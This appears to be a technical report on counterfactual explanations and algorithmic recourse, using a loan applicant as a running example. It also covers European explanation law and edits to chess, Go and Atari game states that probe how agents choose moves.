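Kladny and colleagues first tried DeepBC on handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are also brighter, because thickness affects brightness. When they asked what a digit would have looked like with greater brightness, an intervention produced thin, bright strokes that rarely occur in the data, whereas DeepBC also made the strokes thicker. When they asked about a change in thickness instead, the two methods agreed, as they do for the applicant's salary. Raising the weight on thickness's background term moved DeepBC's answer towards the intervention's. Training with the causal arrow reversed gave different answers, so the method depends on having the right graph.

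They then used photographs of celebrities with four attributes: age, gender, beard and baldness. When they supposed that an elderly woman had had a beard, DeepBC changed her gender, which increased her baldness through the causal equations. A search over the attributes alone also changed her gender but left her baldness as it was. For 500 randomly generated cases, they measured the squared distance each method moved the attributes, the squared distance it moved the background terms, and how improbable the resulting attributes were. Lower is better for all three measures.

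| Method | Change in attributes | Change in background terms | Improbability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over attributes, no causal model | 1.778 | 2.304 | 0.984 |
| Search over an image code, no causal model | 0.852 | 1.286 | 0.153 |
| Intervention | 0.513 | 0.674 | 0.374 |
| DeepBC with a wrong causal graph | 0.690 | 0.504 | 0.311 |
| DeepBC | 0.611 | 0.498 | 0.301 |

DeepBC scores best only in the middle column, which measures nearly the same quantity that the method minimizes. Even there, the version with the wrong graph scores almost as well, and both figures have standard deviations of around 0.9. A search with no causal model produces the most plausible attributes. Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals have no ground truth to check against, so the experiment can show that DeepBC does what its designers intended but not that its answers are correct.

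Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, object that a background close to the actual one can still produce features far from the actual ones. Their method, BRACE, counts both distances:

minimize d_X(x, x′) + λ · d_U(u, u′), where x′ must get the requested output

With λ = 0, this is the nearest-input search of Wachter and colleagues. As λ grows, it approaches DeepBC. For the applicant, with the earlier feature scales of 20,000 and 5,000 and the background scales of 10,000 and 3,000, the explanation at λ = 0 is a balance of 30,000. It doesn't change until λ passes 0.06, when it starts to include the salary. For very large λ, it is a salary of about 82,350 with a balance of about 28,530.

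Fatemi and colleagues also prove that when the equations are invertible, the interventional answer is always one of the backtracking candidates. For the balance of 29,200, that candidate puts the whole change into the background term. The theorem does not guarantee that a backtracking method will choose it.

They tested BRACE on German credit data, with a logistic regression as the classifier and linear causal equations in which age and gender affect the loan amount, which affects the repayment period in months. The table shows the results for a 24-year-old woman whom the model classified as high-risk. The monthly payment is the loan amount divided by the number of months, without interest.

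| Method | Age | Loan (dollars) | Months | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 24 | 4,308 | 48 | 90 |
| Nearest input | 24 | 4,308 | 32.8 | 131 |
| Cheapest intervention (Karimi and colleagues) | 24 | 4,308 | 32.8 | 131 |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | 4,087 | 33.0 | 124 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | 3,736 | 33.3 | 112 |
| DeepBC | 27.2 | 2,727 | 35.7 | 76 |

Fatemi and colleagues argue that an explanation is less useful the further its monthly payment departs from the original. They report increases of 46 per cent for the nearest input and 25 per cent for BRACE at λ = 1.2, but omit DeepBC, which does best by their measure because its payment is only 15 per cent below the original. DeepBC also does best in their other example, a man borrowing 14,027 dollars over 60 months, where the payment rises by 21 per cent with DeepBC and 50 per cent with BRACE at λ = 1.2. A better argument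 for BRACE is that it does not change age, while DeepBC makes the woman three years older and the man nearly five. Two applicants are too few to rank the methods.

### Someone has to choose what counts as close

The main objection to backtracking is that its answer depends on the backtracking conditional. Suppose the bank's analyst decides that salaries are harder to change than the earlier scale implied, and halves the salary scale from 10,000 to 5,000. Measured with the new scale, the smallest change that produces a balance of 29,200 gives a salary of 77,800 and a background term of 5,860. The score falls from 228,000 to 223,800, and "the bank would have approved the loan" becomes false, although the applicant, the bank's model and the causal law are unchanged.

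More data would not generally settle this choice. De Aguas and Jullum (2026) note in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* that records can show how background conditions vary across people, but not how to pair one person's actual background with an alternative one. Fatemi and colleagues criticize the original definition for leaving the choice to the user, but they also show that BRACE is equivalent to using one particular conditional distribution, proportional to exp(−d_X − λ · d_U), so its user still has to choose λ and two distances.

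A program that searches for the nearest input change also needs a choice of distance. But once the change is specified, such as a balance of 29,200, its result depends only on the model. An intervention's result depends on the model and the causal equations. With backtracking, the result depends on the choice of distance even when the change is already specified.

De Aguas and Jullum make part of the choice explicit. The user first selects a scope, which is the set of background terms that may differ. All other terms keep their actual values. If only U₂ may change, the applicant with 29,200 still earns 75,000, and the bank refuses. If only U₁ may change, the salary is 89,000, and the bank approves. In both cases the law allows only one background, so the scales of 10,000 and 3,000 no longer matter. A scope is also easier to explain than a probability distribution, because the bank can say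 "supposing you had earned the same". If the scope is too narrow, no answer exists. With U₂ fixed, nothing can produce a salary of 75,000 together with a balance of 29,200. When no conditional is clearly right, de Aguas and Jullum suggest trying several and reporting how much the answer changes.

The choice is harder when nobody can work out the actual background. Suppose the file contains the balance of 25,000 but not the salary. The applicant might earn 70,000 with a U₂ of 4,000, or 80,000 with a U₂ of 1,000. In *Transporting the Past*, Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) start from the distribution over all such backgrounds and move it as little as possible to backgrounds that fit the supposition. This sends each possible background to the nearest one that fits. With the original scales, the salary rises by 7,000 and U₂ by 2,100 in every case. The first possible applicant would then earn 77,000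 and be refused, while the second would earn 87,000 and be approved.

They also offer a version in which the background terms must remain independent, as causal models often assume. In this example, two independent quantities can always satisfy 0.3 × U₁ + U₂ = 29,200 only if neither of them varies, so the distribution collapses to a single background. Liu and colleagues describe the preference for the smallest move as a modelling choice, and keeping the causal laws intact does not by itself require it.

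### Which reading fits which question

An applicant planning what to do needs the intervention. If they took the backtracking answer as advice, they would save until they had 29,200, return on the same salary, get a score of 221,000 and be refused again. Higher savings are a sign of higher pay, but saving more would not raise their pay. For this reason, von Kügelgen and colleagues and de Aguas and Jullum both treat recourse as a question about interventions. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) calls backtracking better suited to questions about how individuals respond to changed circumstances, because it attributes the difference to those circumstances instead of overriding an equation. The two methods give the applicant the same score after a raise, but after a gift of 4,200, unrestricted backtracking wrongly predicts a higher salary.

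Someone checking how the model works needs the input change, as the example with Shapley values suggested. If a model returns the salary and ignores the balance, backtracking to a balance of 29,200 still raises its output from 75,000 to 82,000. An intervention can also mislead, because a pay raise changes the balance and therefore the output of a model that reads only the balance. An input change avoids both errors and requires no causal law.

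The case for backtracking is strongest when the question is how a past outcome could have been different. Liu and colleagues give the example of a factory where one stop signal halts two production lines. Both lines have stopped. Would line B have kept running if line A had? A technician who is thinking of disconnecting line A is asking about an intervention, which leaves the signal on, so line B still stops. An investigator who wants to know what happened that day would normally be asking the backtracking question. If nothing was broken, line A could have kept running only if there had been no signal, and then line B would have kept running too.

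The same distinction applies to a past refusal. If the applicant suspects a typing error in the file, the input change answers their question. If they want to know what kind of similar applicant the bank would have approved, a salary of 82,350 with a balance of 28,530 is a reasonable answer, because people with more savings often earn more. The bank should then state how it measured closeness, since a different measure would lead to a different applicant.

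Von Kügelgen and colleagues add that backtracking needs less causal knowledge than interventions do, because it uses only the overall mapping from background terms to outcomes. Suppose the employer's pay scale, U₁, sets the salary and also determines a separate payment into the account, so that balance := 0.3 × U₁ + U₂. Every setting of the background terms leads to the same file as before, so all the backtracking answers stay the same. But the salary no longer affects the balance, so setting it to 85,000 gives a score of only 210,000. Because backtracking gives the same answers whether or not the salary affects the balance, it is convenient for explaining the refusal but can't be used to plan a raise.

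People switch between the readings depending on how a question is worded. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, in which participants were more likely to backtrack when asked to consider the causes of a counterfactual event, while most did not backtrack when asked directly about its effects. "If your balance had been 29,200" gives the applicant neither cue, so a bank that uses the sentence should say whether it also assumes a different salary.

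## Recommending actions instead of changed features

The applicant with a salary of 75,000 dollars and a balance of 25,000 wants recourse, meaning actions that would turn the refusal into an approval. A nearest-input search gives them a target, a balance of 30,000, but not the actions that would get them there. Karimi and colleagues propose searching over actions instead. They treat each action as an intervention, compute its effects, and look for the set of interventions that changes the decision with the least effort.

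### The cheapest set of interventions

The optimization problem is

minimize cost(A; x) over the permitted sets of interventions A

subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x), where x_A = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

Here h is the classifier and F is the set of causal equations, which turn background terms into features. F⁻¹(x) recovers the person's background terms from their record, and F_A recomputes the features after the interventions replace some of the equations. The search therefore carries out Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction for every candidate action. The user can also require x_A to be plausible. The integer-programming method of Ustun, Spangher and Liu has nearly the same form, but it adds the changes directly to the record and ignores their effects on other features.

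With the earlier scales of 20,000 for salary and 5,000 for balance, saving another 5,000 has a cost of 1.0. A raise to 85,000 has a cost of 0.5 and is also enough, because the applicant saves part of it. The raise brings the balance to 28,000, which puts the new record at a distance of 1.1 from the original, so a nearest-input search would rank it behind the record that only changes the balance to 30,000. The distance includes the 3,000 in extra savings, but the cost does not, because the savings follow from the raise without a further action. Karimi and colleagues scale each feature by its range instead and also find that the raise has about half the cost.

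"Algorithmic Recourse: from Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions" proves that, in general, acting on the features in a counterfactual explanation produces the record the explanation describes only if those features affect no others. In the paper's loan example, a deposit into the applicant's bank account meets this condition, but a raise doesn't, because it also increases the account balance. An applicant who aims for a salary of 100,000 because an explanation named that figure therefore asks for 15,000 more than necessary.

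An applicant who follows the advice can also still be rejected. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that looks at the gap between income and spending. Suppose the gap must be at least 10,000 dollars, and an applicant earns 10,000 and spends 5,000. The nearest approved input has an income of 15,000 and the same spending. But if people spend half of any extra income, a raise of 5,000 widens the gap only to 7,500, and the applicant needs a raise of 10,000. If people spend all of any extra income, no raise is enough.

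The applicant could make the original advice work by holding spending at 5,000, but this second intervention takes effort that the distance between the two records doesn't include. Karimi and colleagues also prove that their optimal action never takes more effort than a working action taken from a counterfactual explanation. This is almost true by definition, because any such action that is feasible is already among the candidates.

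To test how much effort this could save, they used German credit data with four features: gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. They estimated the causal equations by linear regression. One 32-year-old man wanted to borrow 1,938 dollars over 24 months, and the model classified him as risky. His nearest counterfactual required him to wait six years. The interventions requiring the least effort were to wait one year and borrow 800 dollars less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42 per cent less effort than the changes in the nearest counterfactual.

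For 50 applicants with unfavourable predictions, actions taken from nearest counterfactuals scored on average 39 per cent higher on the chosen cost function than the lowest-scoring interventions when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent higher when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on the fitted equations and the cost function, and do not reflect the applicants' own views on which action would be easier.

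Setting a balance from outside replaces the savings law, but someone who borrows money from family to increase their balance can go on saving. Karimi and colleagues treat such borrowing as an additive intervention, which adds an amount to whatever the equation produces. Suppose the applicant gets a raise to 80,000 and borrows 2,500 from family. The raise adds 1,500 in savings, so the balance reaches 29,000 and the score 225,000. A program that instead set the balance to 27,500 would leave out the extra savings and predict a refusal, with a score of 217,500.

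Some features can change even though nobody can act on them directly. A credit score, for example, may rise after someone pays off a debt. One action may also change several features at once. If the applicant gets the raise by changing employers, their income goes up but their length of employment resets to zero.

Another approach still searches for a changed record but requires it to be consistent with causal relations. Plečko and colleagues class a 2019 paper by Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, on preserving causal constraints in counterfactual explanations, with the causal methods. In the loan example, such a constraint would rule out a salary of 100,000 with an unchanged balance and allow a salary of 85,000 with a balance of 28,000. This makes the explanation more realistic, but an applicant could still read it as two tasks, earning 10,000 more and saving another 3,000, when the extra savings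 follow from the higher salary.

### When nobody knows the equations

The raise to 85,000 is enough only if the applicant saves 30 per cent of the increase. If the applicant actually saves 20 per cent, the balance rises to 27,000, the score is 220,000, and the bank refuses again. A deposit of 5,000 doesn't carry this risk, because the balance affects no other feature.

Collecting more data doesn't fully remove the risk. Plečko and colleagues show why with two models that fit any dataset equally well. Let X be 1 if an applicant has taken a budgeting course and 0 otherwise, let W be a savings score, and let U be a normally distributed background term with mean zero. The bank approves anyone whose W is at least 1. In both models, W is U for people who haven't taken the course. For people who have, W is 1 + U in one model and 1 − U in the other.

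Because U is as likely to be positive as negative, both models predict the same scores for any group, even in a randomized trial of the course. But for someone without the course whose W is 0.5, the course would have raised their score to 1.5 in one model and left it at 0.5 in the other, so they would have got the loan in only one model.

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar pair to prove that if the features acted on affect others, no one can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, whatever data they have. Even the true equations may not be enough, because a person's record does not always determine their background terms.

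Two methods recommend actions that will probably work. Both require the causal graph, which shows which features affect which, and assume that no hidden variable affects more than one feature.

One remedy replaces the single set of equations with a probability distribution over many sets. It assumes that each feature is a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and it uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to represent uncertainty about that function. Every action then has a distribution of possible results for this person. The program looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

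mean of h ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of h

where h is the classifier's probability of a favourable outcome. A higher γ makes the advice more cautious.

To apply this to the applicant's score, suppose the savings rate has a mean of 30 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A raise of Δ then adds 2.5 × Δ to the score on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 × Δ. With γ = 2, we subtract two standard deviations from the mean, which leaves 2 × Δ. This must reach 25,000, so the applicant needs a raise of 12,500 instead of 10,000. The cost rises from 0.5 to 0.625, which is still less than the cost of saving 5,000.

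The other remedy doesn't assume a form for the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action among people who match the person on the features that the action can't affect. It loses some information by ignoring the person's other features. Suppose U₂, the part of a balance that salary doesn't explain, averages zero across applicants. The typical person on 85,000 then has a balance of 25,500 and a score of 212,500, so the method would recommend a salary of 90,000, where the typical score reaches 225,000. But this applicant saves 2,500 more than is typical for their salary and needs only 85,000.

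Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested these methods on simulated people. They knew the true equations behind the simulations, so they could check whether each recommendation worked. The table shows the percentage of recommendations that worked and, in brackets, the average size of the recommended actions as a percentage of the features' range. The last two columns come from a seven-feature simulation based on the German credit data.

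| Method | Linear equations | Nonlinear, additive noise | Non-additive noise | Loans, linear classifier | Loans, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100 (10.9) | 100 (20.1) | 100 (13.2) | 100 (15.8) | 100 (11.0) |
| One set of fitted linear equations | 100 (11.0) | 54 (20.6) | 98 (14.0) | 19 (15.4) | 80 (11.0) |
| One set of fitted flexible equations | 90 (10.7) | 91 (20.6) | 70 (13.2) | 41 (15.6) | 87 (11.1) |
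| Distribution over equations | 100 (12.2) | 100 (21.9) | 95 (13.4) | 100 (18.0) | 100 (11.7) |
| Average effect among similar people | 89 (12.1) | 98 (26.0) | 100 (13.6) | 94 (23.7) | 95 (12.0) |

A single set of fitted equations can be a poor basis for advice. For loans with a linear classifier, the actions recommended using fitted linear equations were nearly the right size, yet four out of five failed, probably because the search stops as soon as it reaches a predicted approval, which leaves no room for error. Averaging over many equations led to somewhat larger actions, all of which worked. The subgroup method did best where the noise was not additive, because it doesn't assume additive noise. It often required larger actions, as in the applicant's case.

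### Getting approved and becoming creditworthy

All of these methods aim to change the model's decision, but an action can do that without making the person any more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to increase a credit score, which it calls gaming, as opposed to improvement.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a software job. In this example, a master's degree makes people better engineers, while activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is mostly a result of being a good engineer. Someone can install a tool that submits code automatically every day, which improves their record but not their skill.

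Causal recourse, as Karimi and colleagues define it, could recommend the tool if it costs less than a degree. Improvement-focused recourse changes the condition that an action must meet:

causal recourse: P(the model accepts the person after the action, given x and do(a)) ≥ t

improvement-focused recourse: P(the person is qualified after the action, given x and do(a)) ≥ t

Here t is the required probability of success. In both cases the program searches for the action a that meets the condition and takes the least effort. Under the improvement condition it recommends only actions on causes of the qualification, because changing an effect does not change the qualification itself. If the model is accurate, becoming qualified will usually reverse the decision too.

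*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) compares the methods in simulations. Where people could easily game the model, nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse improved almost no one's actual qualifications, while improvement-focused recourse reliably improved them. Where every feature caused the outcome, causal recourse also led to improvement. The improvement-focused actions took more effort.

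Applicants can reasonably object to that extra effort. Someone who would repay the loan but was misjudged by the model needs only to be approved. The method also requires more causal knowledge, because the lender has to know what makes people repay as well as how the features affect each other. But an applicant who games the model and can't repay may end up worse off than one the bank refused.

### Advice that many people follow

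Gaming can also stop working when the model is retrained. In an earlier example, the bank's retrained model gave the balance less weight, so an applicant who had saved the recommended amount was refused again. The bank's own advice could cause such a change. If many applicants borrow 5,000 dollars for a week to reach a balance of 30,000, that balance predicts repayment less well, and a retrained model will give it less weight.

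König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if everyone the original model would accept is still accepted after the best possible refit. The refitted model learns from a mixture of ordinary applicants and refused applicants who followed the advice, and this must hold for every such mixture. They prove that, without hidden common causes, advice can become invalid only if it tells people to change an effect of the outcome, or if the decision or the advice depends on such an effect.

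In their example of changing an effect, a psychiatric facility decides each day whether a patient can go out, using a long-term risk score and a short examination of the patient's mood. Suppose refused patients learn to give better answers while their actual risk stays the same. The examination then becomes less informative, and the refitted model relies more on the long-term score. Patients with an unfavourable long-term score are refused again, although their new answers would have satisfied the original model.

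The other problem can arise even when the advice is to change a cause. Suppose half of all job applicants have a degree. All applicants with a degree are active on GitHub, and 55 per cent of them are qualified. Among applicants without a degree, only the qualified ones are active on GitHub. The company accepts a group if at least half of its members are qualified, so it refuses only applicants who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity.

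These people then get degrees and become active on GitHub. The degree makes them more likely to be qualified, but only about 18 per cent become so, because those refused tended to have little of an unobserved quality that also affects qualification. Once they make up 20 per cent of the data, the qualified share of everyone with a degree and GitHub activity falls to about 43 per cent. The refitted model refuses the whole group, including people who had their degrees from the start.

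König and colleagues identify two cases in which advice that avoids changing effects stays valid. In one, the relevant background conditions are drawn afresh before the next decision, like the weather on the day of the patient's outing. In the other, the background conditions stay the same, and the equations have a form, such as linear with additive noise, for which the records before and after the action contain the same information about those conditions.

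The experiments covered five kinds of simulated equations and a dataset on first-year college grades, with a fitted linear causal model. Nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse made the desired outcome less likely, given the same features, in every simulated setting. On the college data, acceptance among people who had followed advice from these two methods fell by nearly 80 per cent after refitting. With improvement-focused recourse, acceptance rates didn't change in any setting, including some that the theory doesn't cover.

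The size of the fall depends partly on the experimental design. Each setting had one cause and one effect, and König and colleagues made the effect easier to change than the cause so that the methods would differ. The results show how much damage gaming can do when it is the easiest option, but not how often lenders face that situation.

A lender can also change its model to make gaming less attractive. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* trains classifiers that account for how applicants will respond and how their actions will affect both the features and the true outcome. On real and partly simulated credit data, these classifiers gave people less incentive to manipulate features that don't affect repayment. Training is harder because the problem is no longer convex, so a search can stop at a local minimum.

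### The same person at a later date

Applicants also reapply later, when their circumstances may have changed, but an interventional counterfactual keeps all the background terms fixed. Plečko and colleagues argue that this is the wrong quantity for recourse, since only some background terms persist between attempts.

They use a student who fails an exam and can take it again two weeks later. The score is

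score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where office hours is 1 if the student attended them and 0 otherwise. The other terms are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The pass mark is 1, and the student scored 0 without attending office hours.

If nothing else changed, attending would raise the score to exactly 1, and the student would pass. But if ability stays the same while stress and sleep are drawn again, the new score, given the first result, has a mean of 1 and a variance of 10/3, so the chance of passing is only 50 per cent.

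#### What ordinary records can reveal

Plečko and colleagues call their main assumption post-recourse stability. It requires that background terms stay the same for features the action doesn't affect. For features it does affect, the permanent part of the background term must stay the same, and the temporary part must come from the same distribution as before. The assumption fails if practice makes people do better on a second attempt, or if more stress makes them do worse.

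Under this assumption, a feature's distribution given its causes is the same before and after an action, so it can be estimated from records of people before they act. These records can't show how closely a person's new position in the distribution will match their old one. For example, someone who saved more than most people with the same salary may or may not still do so after their salary changes.

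The method represents this link with a copula, a function that connects two distributions through their percentiles. It uses Frank's copula, which has a parameter τ. When τ = 1, each person keeps the same percentile, and when τ = 0, the old percentile gives no information about the new one.

The applicant's chance of approval can depend heavily on τ. Suppose U₂ is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2,500. The applicant's balance is then at the 84th percentile for people earning 75,000. At τ = 1, it stays at the 84th percentile when the applicant's income rises to 85,000, so the new balance is 28,000, just enough for approval. At τ = 0, the new balance is a random draw from the balances of people earning 85,000, and the chance of approval is 16 per cent.

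Since τ can't be determined from ordinary records, Plečko and colleagues recommend trying several values, as they did with data on 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit. The action raised the share of accounts without late payments to 85 per cent and cut the ratio of revolving debt to the credit limit to 20 per cent. As τ fell from 1 to 0.7, the predicted results became more spread out, and the probability of success was different for each value of τ.

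#### Learning from people who acted

A lender that keeps records of the same people before and after they act can estimate τ. It can also test the copula by comparing the observed pairs of percentiles with those the fitted copula would produce. The test repeats the estimation on simulated data so ordinary errors in estimating the percentiles don't make a correct model look wrong.

A rejection can mean that a different copula is needed, that post-recourse stability fails, or that the causal graph is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Plečko and colleagues tried the test on partly simulated credit data with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 pairs. When the copula model was correct, the p-values were spread almost evenly, as they should be. When everyone's percentile could only rise after the action, the p-values clustered near zero, so the test usually detected the problem.

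If the test rejects the model, the lender can predict each feature's new value directly from its old value and from the old and new values of its causes. This requires many more records of people who acted. For linear equations with normally distributed noise, Plečko and colleagues prove that using the old values reduces the unavoidable prediction error from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation between the old and new noise. A correlation of 0.6 would cut this error by 36 per cent. With few records, however, the extra estimation can add more error than it removes.

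In a simulation where the copula model was wrong, this method came closest to the true distribution of results, followed by a method that ignored the old records and then by the copula model.

These tests used simulated outcomes. Real records would add another difficulty, because only refused applicants have a reason to act, and those who act may be more determined than those who don't. The method can correct for this if the chance of acting depends only on recorded features, but loan files are unlikely to record determination.

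### What European law asks for

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a case about automated credit scoring, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. The case concerned Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. According to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the case arose because an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

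The Court's suggestion describes what this report calls an input change. It concerns what the result would have been if different data had gone into the score. A bank could answer that question by saying, "With a balance of 30,000, we would have approved the loan." It wouldn't have to explain how the applicant could reach that balance, what else would change on the way, or whether it will use the same model next year.

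This fits the purpose of the right. The German data-protection blog datenschutz-notizen quotes the Court's requirement that the company explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A customer who wants to challenge a past score needs to know how the system used their data, and an input change can help show that. Advice about future actions requires the causal knowledge discussed above, which a scoring company may not have.

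Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't mention recourse.

It is unclear from the AI Act's new dates alone whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 before December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act, moved the obligations for high-risk systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new dates apply to the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement doesn't by itself give it a new date. But the article applies only to systems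 that count as high-risk, and the rules for classifying them are in one of the postponed sections.

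## Editing the game state an agent sees

A loan applicant has to act in the world to change their file, but an experimenter can change the state of a game directly, for instance by taking a rook off a chessboard and asking the program for its move again. Let s be the current state and π the agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions. The experimenter lists the permitted edits, gives each one a cost, and solves

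minimize cost(e) over the permitted edits e, subject to π(e(s)) ≠ π(s)

To learn why the agent didn't take a particular action a′, the experimenter requires π(e(s)) = a′ instead. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "counterfactual state" for a minimally changed state in which the policy chooses another action. Finding such a state has the same form as finding the nearest input with a different output, except that the game's rules determine which edited states make sense.

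### Taking pieces off a chessboard

Suppose White is to move in a chess position with two kings and 12 other pieces. The rules require both kings, so an edit removes one or more of the other 12, and its size is the number of pieces removed. The experimenter records the program's move, then removes each of the 12 pieces in turn, putting it back before removing the next, and records the program's move each time. If the move never changes, the experimenter tries removing each of the 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. After at most 78 edited positions, the experimenter has either found a smallest edit that changes the move or proved that any such edit removes at least three pieces. There are 220 sets of three and 4,095 non-empty sets in all, which a computer can still check if the program answers quickly.

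The order of the search depends on how the size of an edit is measured. If removing a pawn counts as 1, a knight as 3 and a queen as 9, removing two pawns is a smaller edit than removing one knight, so the search should try it first. If a program's choice varies from run to run, its move may change without any edit, so it makes sense to run it several times on the original position before removing anything.

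Suppose a chess program plays a knight move, but removing a black bishop makes it play a rook move instead. This change shows that the choice depended on the bishop's presence, given where the other pieces stood, but it doesn't show why. The bishop may have guarded a square, blocked a file or been the knight's target, or the program may choose a different plan when White is a bishop ahead. The change is also no evidence that either move is good.

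A piece may matter even if removing it doesn't change the move. If two black pieces guard the square that White's queen needs, removing one leaves the square guarded, and only removing both changes the move. The loan refused on two grounds had the same structure. Removing the knight always changes the move, because the program can't move a missing piece, so this removal is uninformative. Excluding the knight leaves 11 informative single removals and 55 pairs.

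Some removals produce illegal positions. If the bishop stood between Black's king and a white rook, removing it would let White capture the king, which the rules don't allow. The program has no sensible answer for such a position, so a flip there is poor evidence of how it normally plays.

An edited position may be legal but unreachable from the current one. For example, pawns never move backwards, so no continuation of the game could return a white pawn from e4 to e2. Putting the pawn back can still show what the agent's present choice depends on, but predicting what the agent will do later in the game requires states that play can reach from the current position.

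### Pieces that matter to one move

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) removed pieces one at a time to draw saliency maps, which are pictures that mark each part of an input by how much it supposedly matters. Their method, SARFA, compares the program's Q-values before and after each removal, rather than only checking whether its chosen move changes. Q-values are the program's estimates of how well it will do after each possible move. SARFA compares only moves that are legal in both positions.

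Let â be the move to explain, s the original position and s′ the position without the piece. SARFA first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1 and measures how much of its share â loses:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

It then measures how much the removal rearranges the other moves. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the other moves' shares after and before the removal. The score combines the two:

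K = 1 / (1 + D)

score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is high only if â loses a large share and the other moves keep their relative positions.

In one of the paper's positions, the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. A white knight protects the bishop there. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, although losing it would make every move worse. A black pawn on c6 also plays no part, but removing it would make a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive. Here are made-up Q-values for three moves, with A as the move to b6 and B as the move to b4:

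| Piece removed | Values of A, B, C | Best move | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 1 | A | – | – | – |
| White queen | −1, −2, −2 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White knight | 0, 1, 1 | B or C | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Black pawn | 2, 3, 1 | B | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

An earlier method, published by Iyer and colleagues in 2018, scores a piece by how much removing it lowers A's own value. Removing the queen doesn't change the choice, but this method would give it the highest score, 3, while SARFA gives it zero.

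A search for edits that flip the move would not distinguish the knight from the pawn, because removing either one changes the move. But removing the knight spoils A, while removing the pawn leaves A as good as before and improves B. The knight therefore helps explain why A works, and the pawn helps explain why the program didn't play B. SARFA lowers the pawn's score because it is meant to explain only why A works.

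Puri and colleagues showed 15 chess puzzles to 40 good club players, rated between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 57 per cent of the puzzles without a map, 72 per cent with SARFA's maps, and 41 and 25 per cent with maps from two earlier methods. (The article's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than none, but its table lists them at 25 per cent.) A map that marks the pieces involved in the right move works as a hint, so the result shows that SARFA's maps contain useful information about the puzzle, but it isn't direct evidence that the players understood how Stockfish chooses its moves.

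SARFA removes one piece at a time, so it would miss the two pieces guarding the queen's square. Because it only removes pieces, it also can't show that an empty square mattered. Puri and colleagues mention both limits and suggest edits that add pieces.

### Stones that should make no difference

Researchers have added pieces to positions in the board game Go to find faults in a program rather than to explain good moves. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) describes a search for one or two "meaningless" stones that change a program's choice of move even though they do not affect the outcome of the game. In one position, two such stones lead KataGo, a well-known Go program, to stop attacking a group of white stones and try to save some black ones instead, a mistake that would probably lose the game.

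Requiring the added stones to be harmless makes it possible to tell when a changed move is a mistake. When removing a bishop changes a chess program's move, the program may be right both times, because the best move may be different without the bishop. But if adding stones to a Go board leaves the outcome of the game the same, a switch from a good move to a losing one is a mistake. Adversarial attacks on images also look for harmless changes that alter a model's output, but the rules of Go provide a firmer test of harmlessness than a person's impression of two pictures.

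The attack succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against the neural networks alone, and over 58 per cent of the time against agents that also looked ahead with 50 simulated continuations. Looking ahead therefore seems to correct some of the networks' errors. But 50 simulations is a small search for a Go program, and these figures don't show how many errors would remain after a longer search.

Trying every edit is much harder in Go than in the chess example. With 250 empty points and two colours, there are 500 ways to add one stone and 124,500 ways to add two, before excluding stones that would be illegal or would matter. If the program runs 50 simulations for each pair, checking them all takes more than six million simulations for one position.

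### Generating edited Atari screens

A chess position is a short list of pieces, but many agents that play video games receive only pixels. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained networks to draw edited screens for agents that play Atari games from the late 1970s and 1980s. The method works as follows:

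1. The agent's own network turns the screen into 256 numbers, and its last layer turns these into a probability for each action.
2. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. A generator learns to redraw the screen from these 16 numbers together with the agent's action probabilities.
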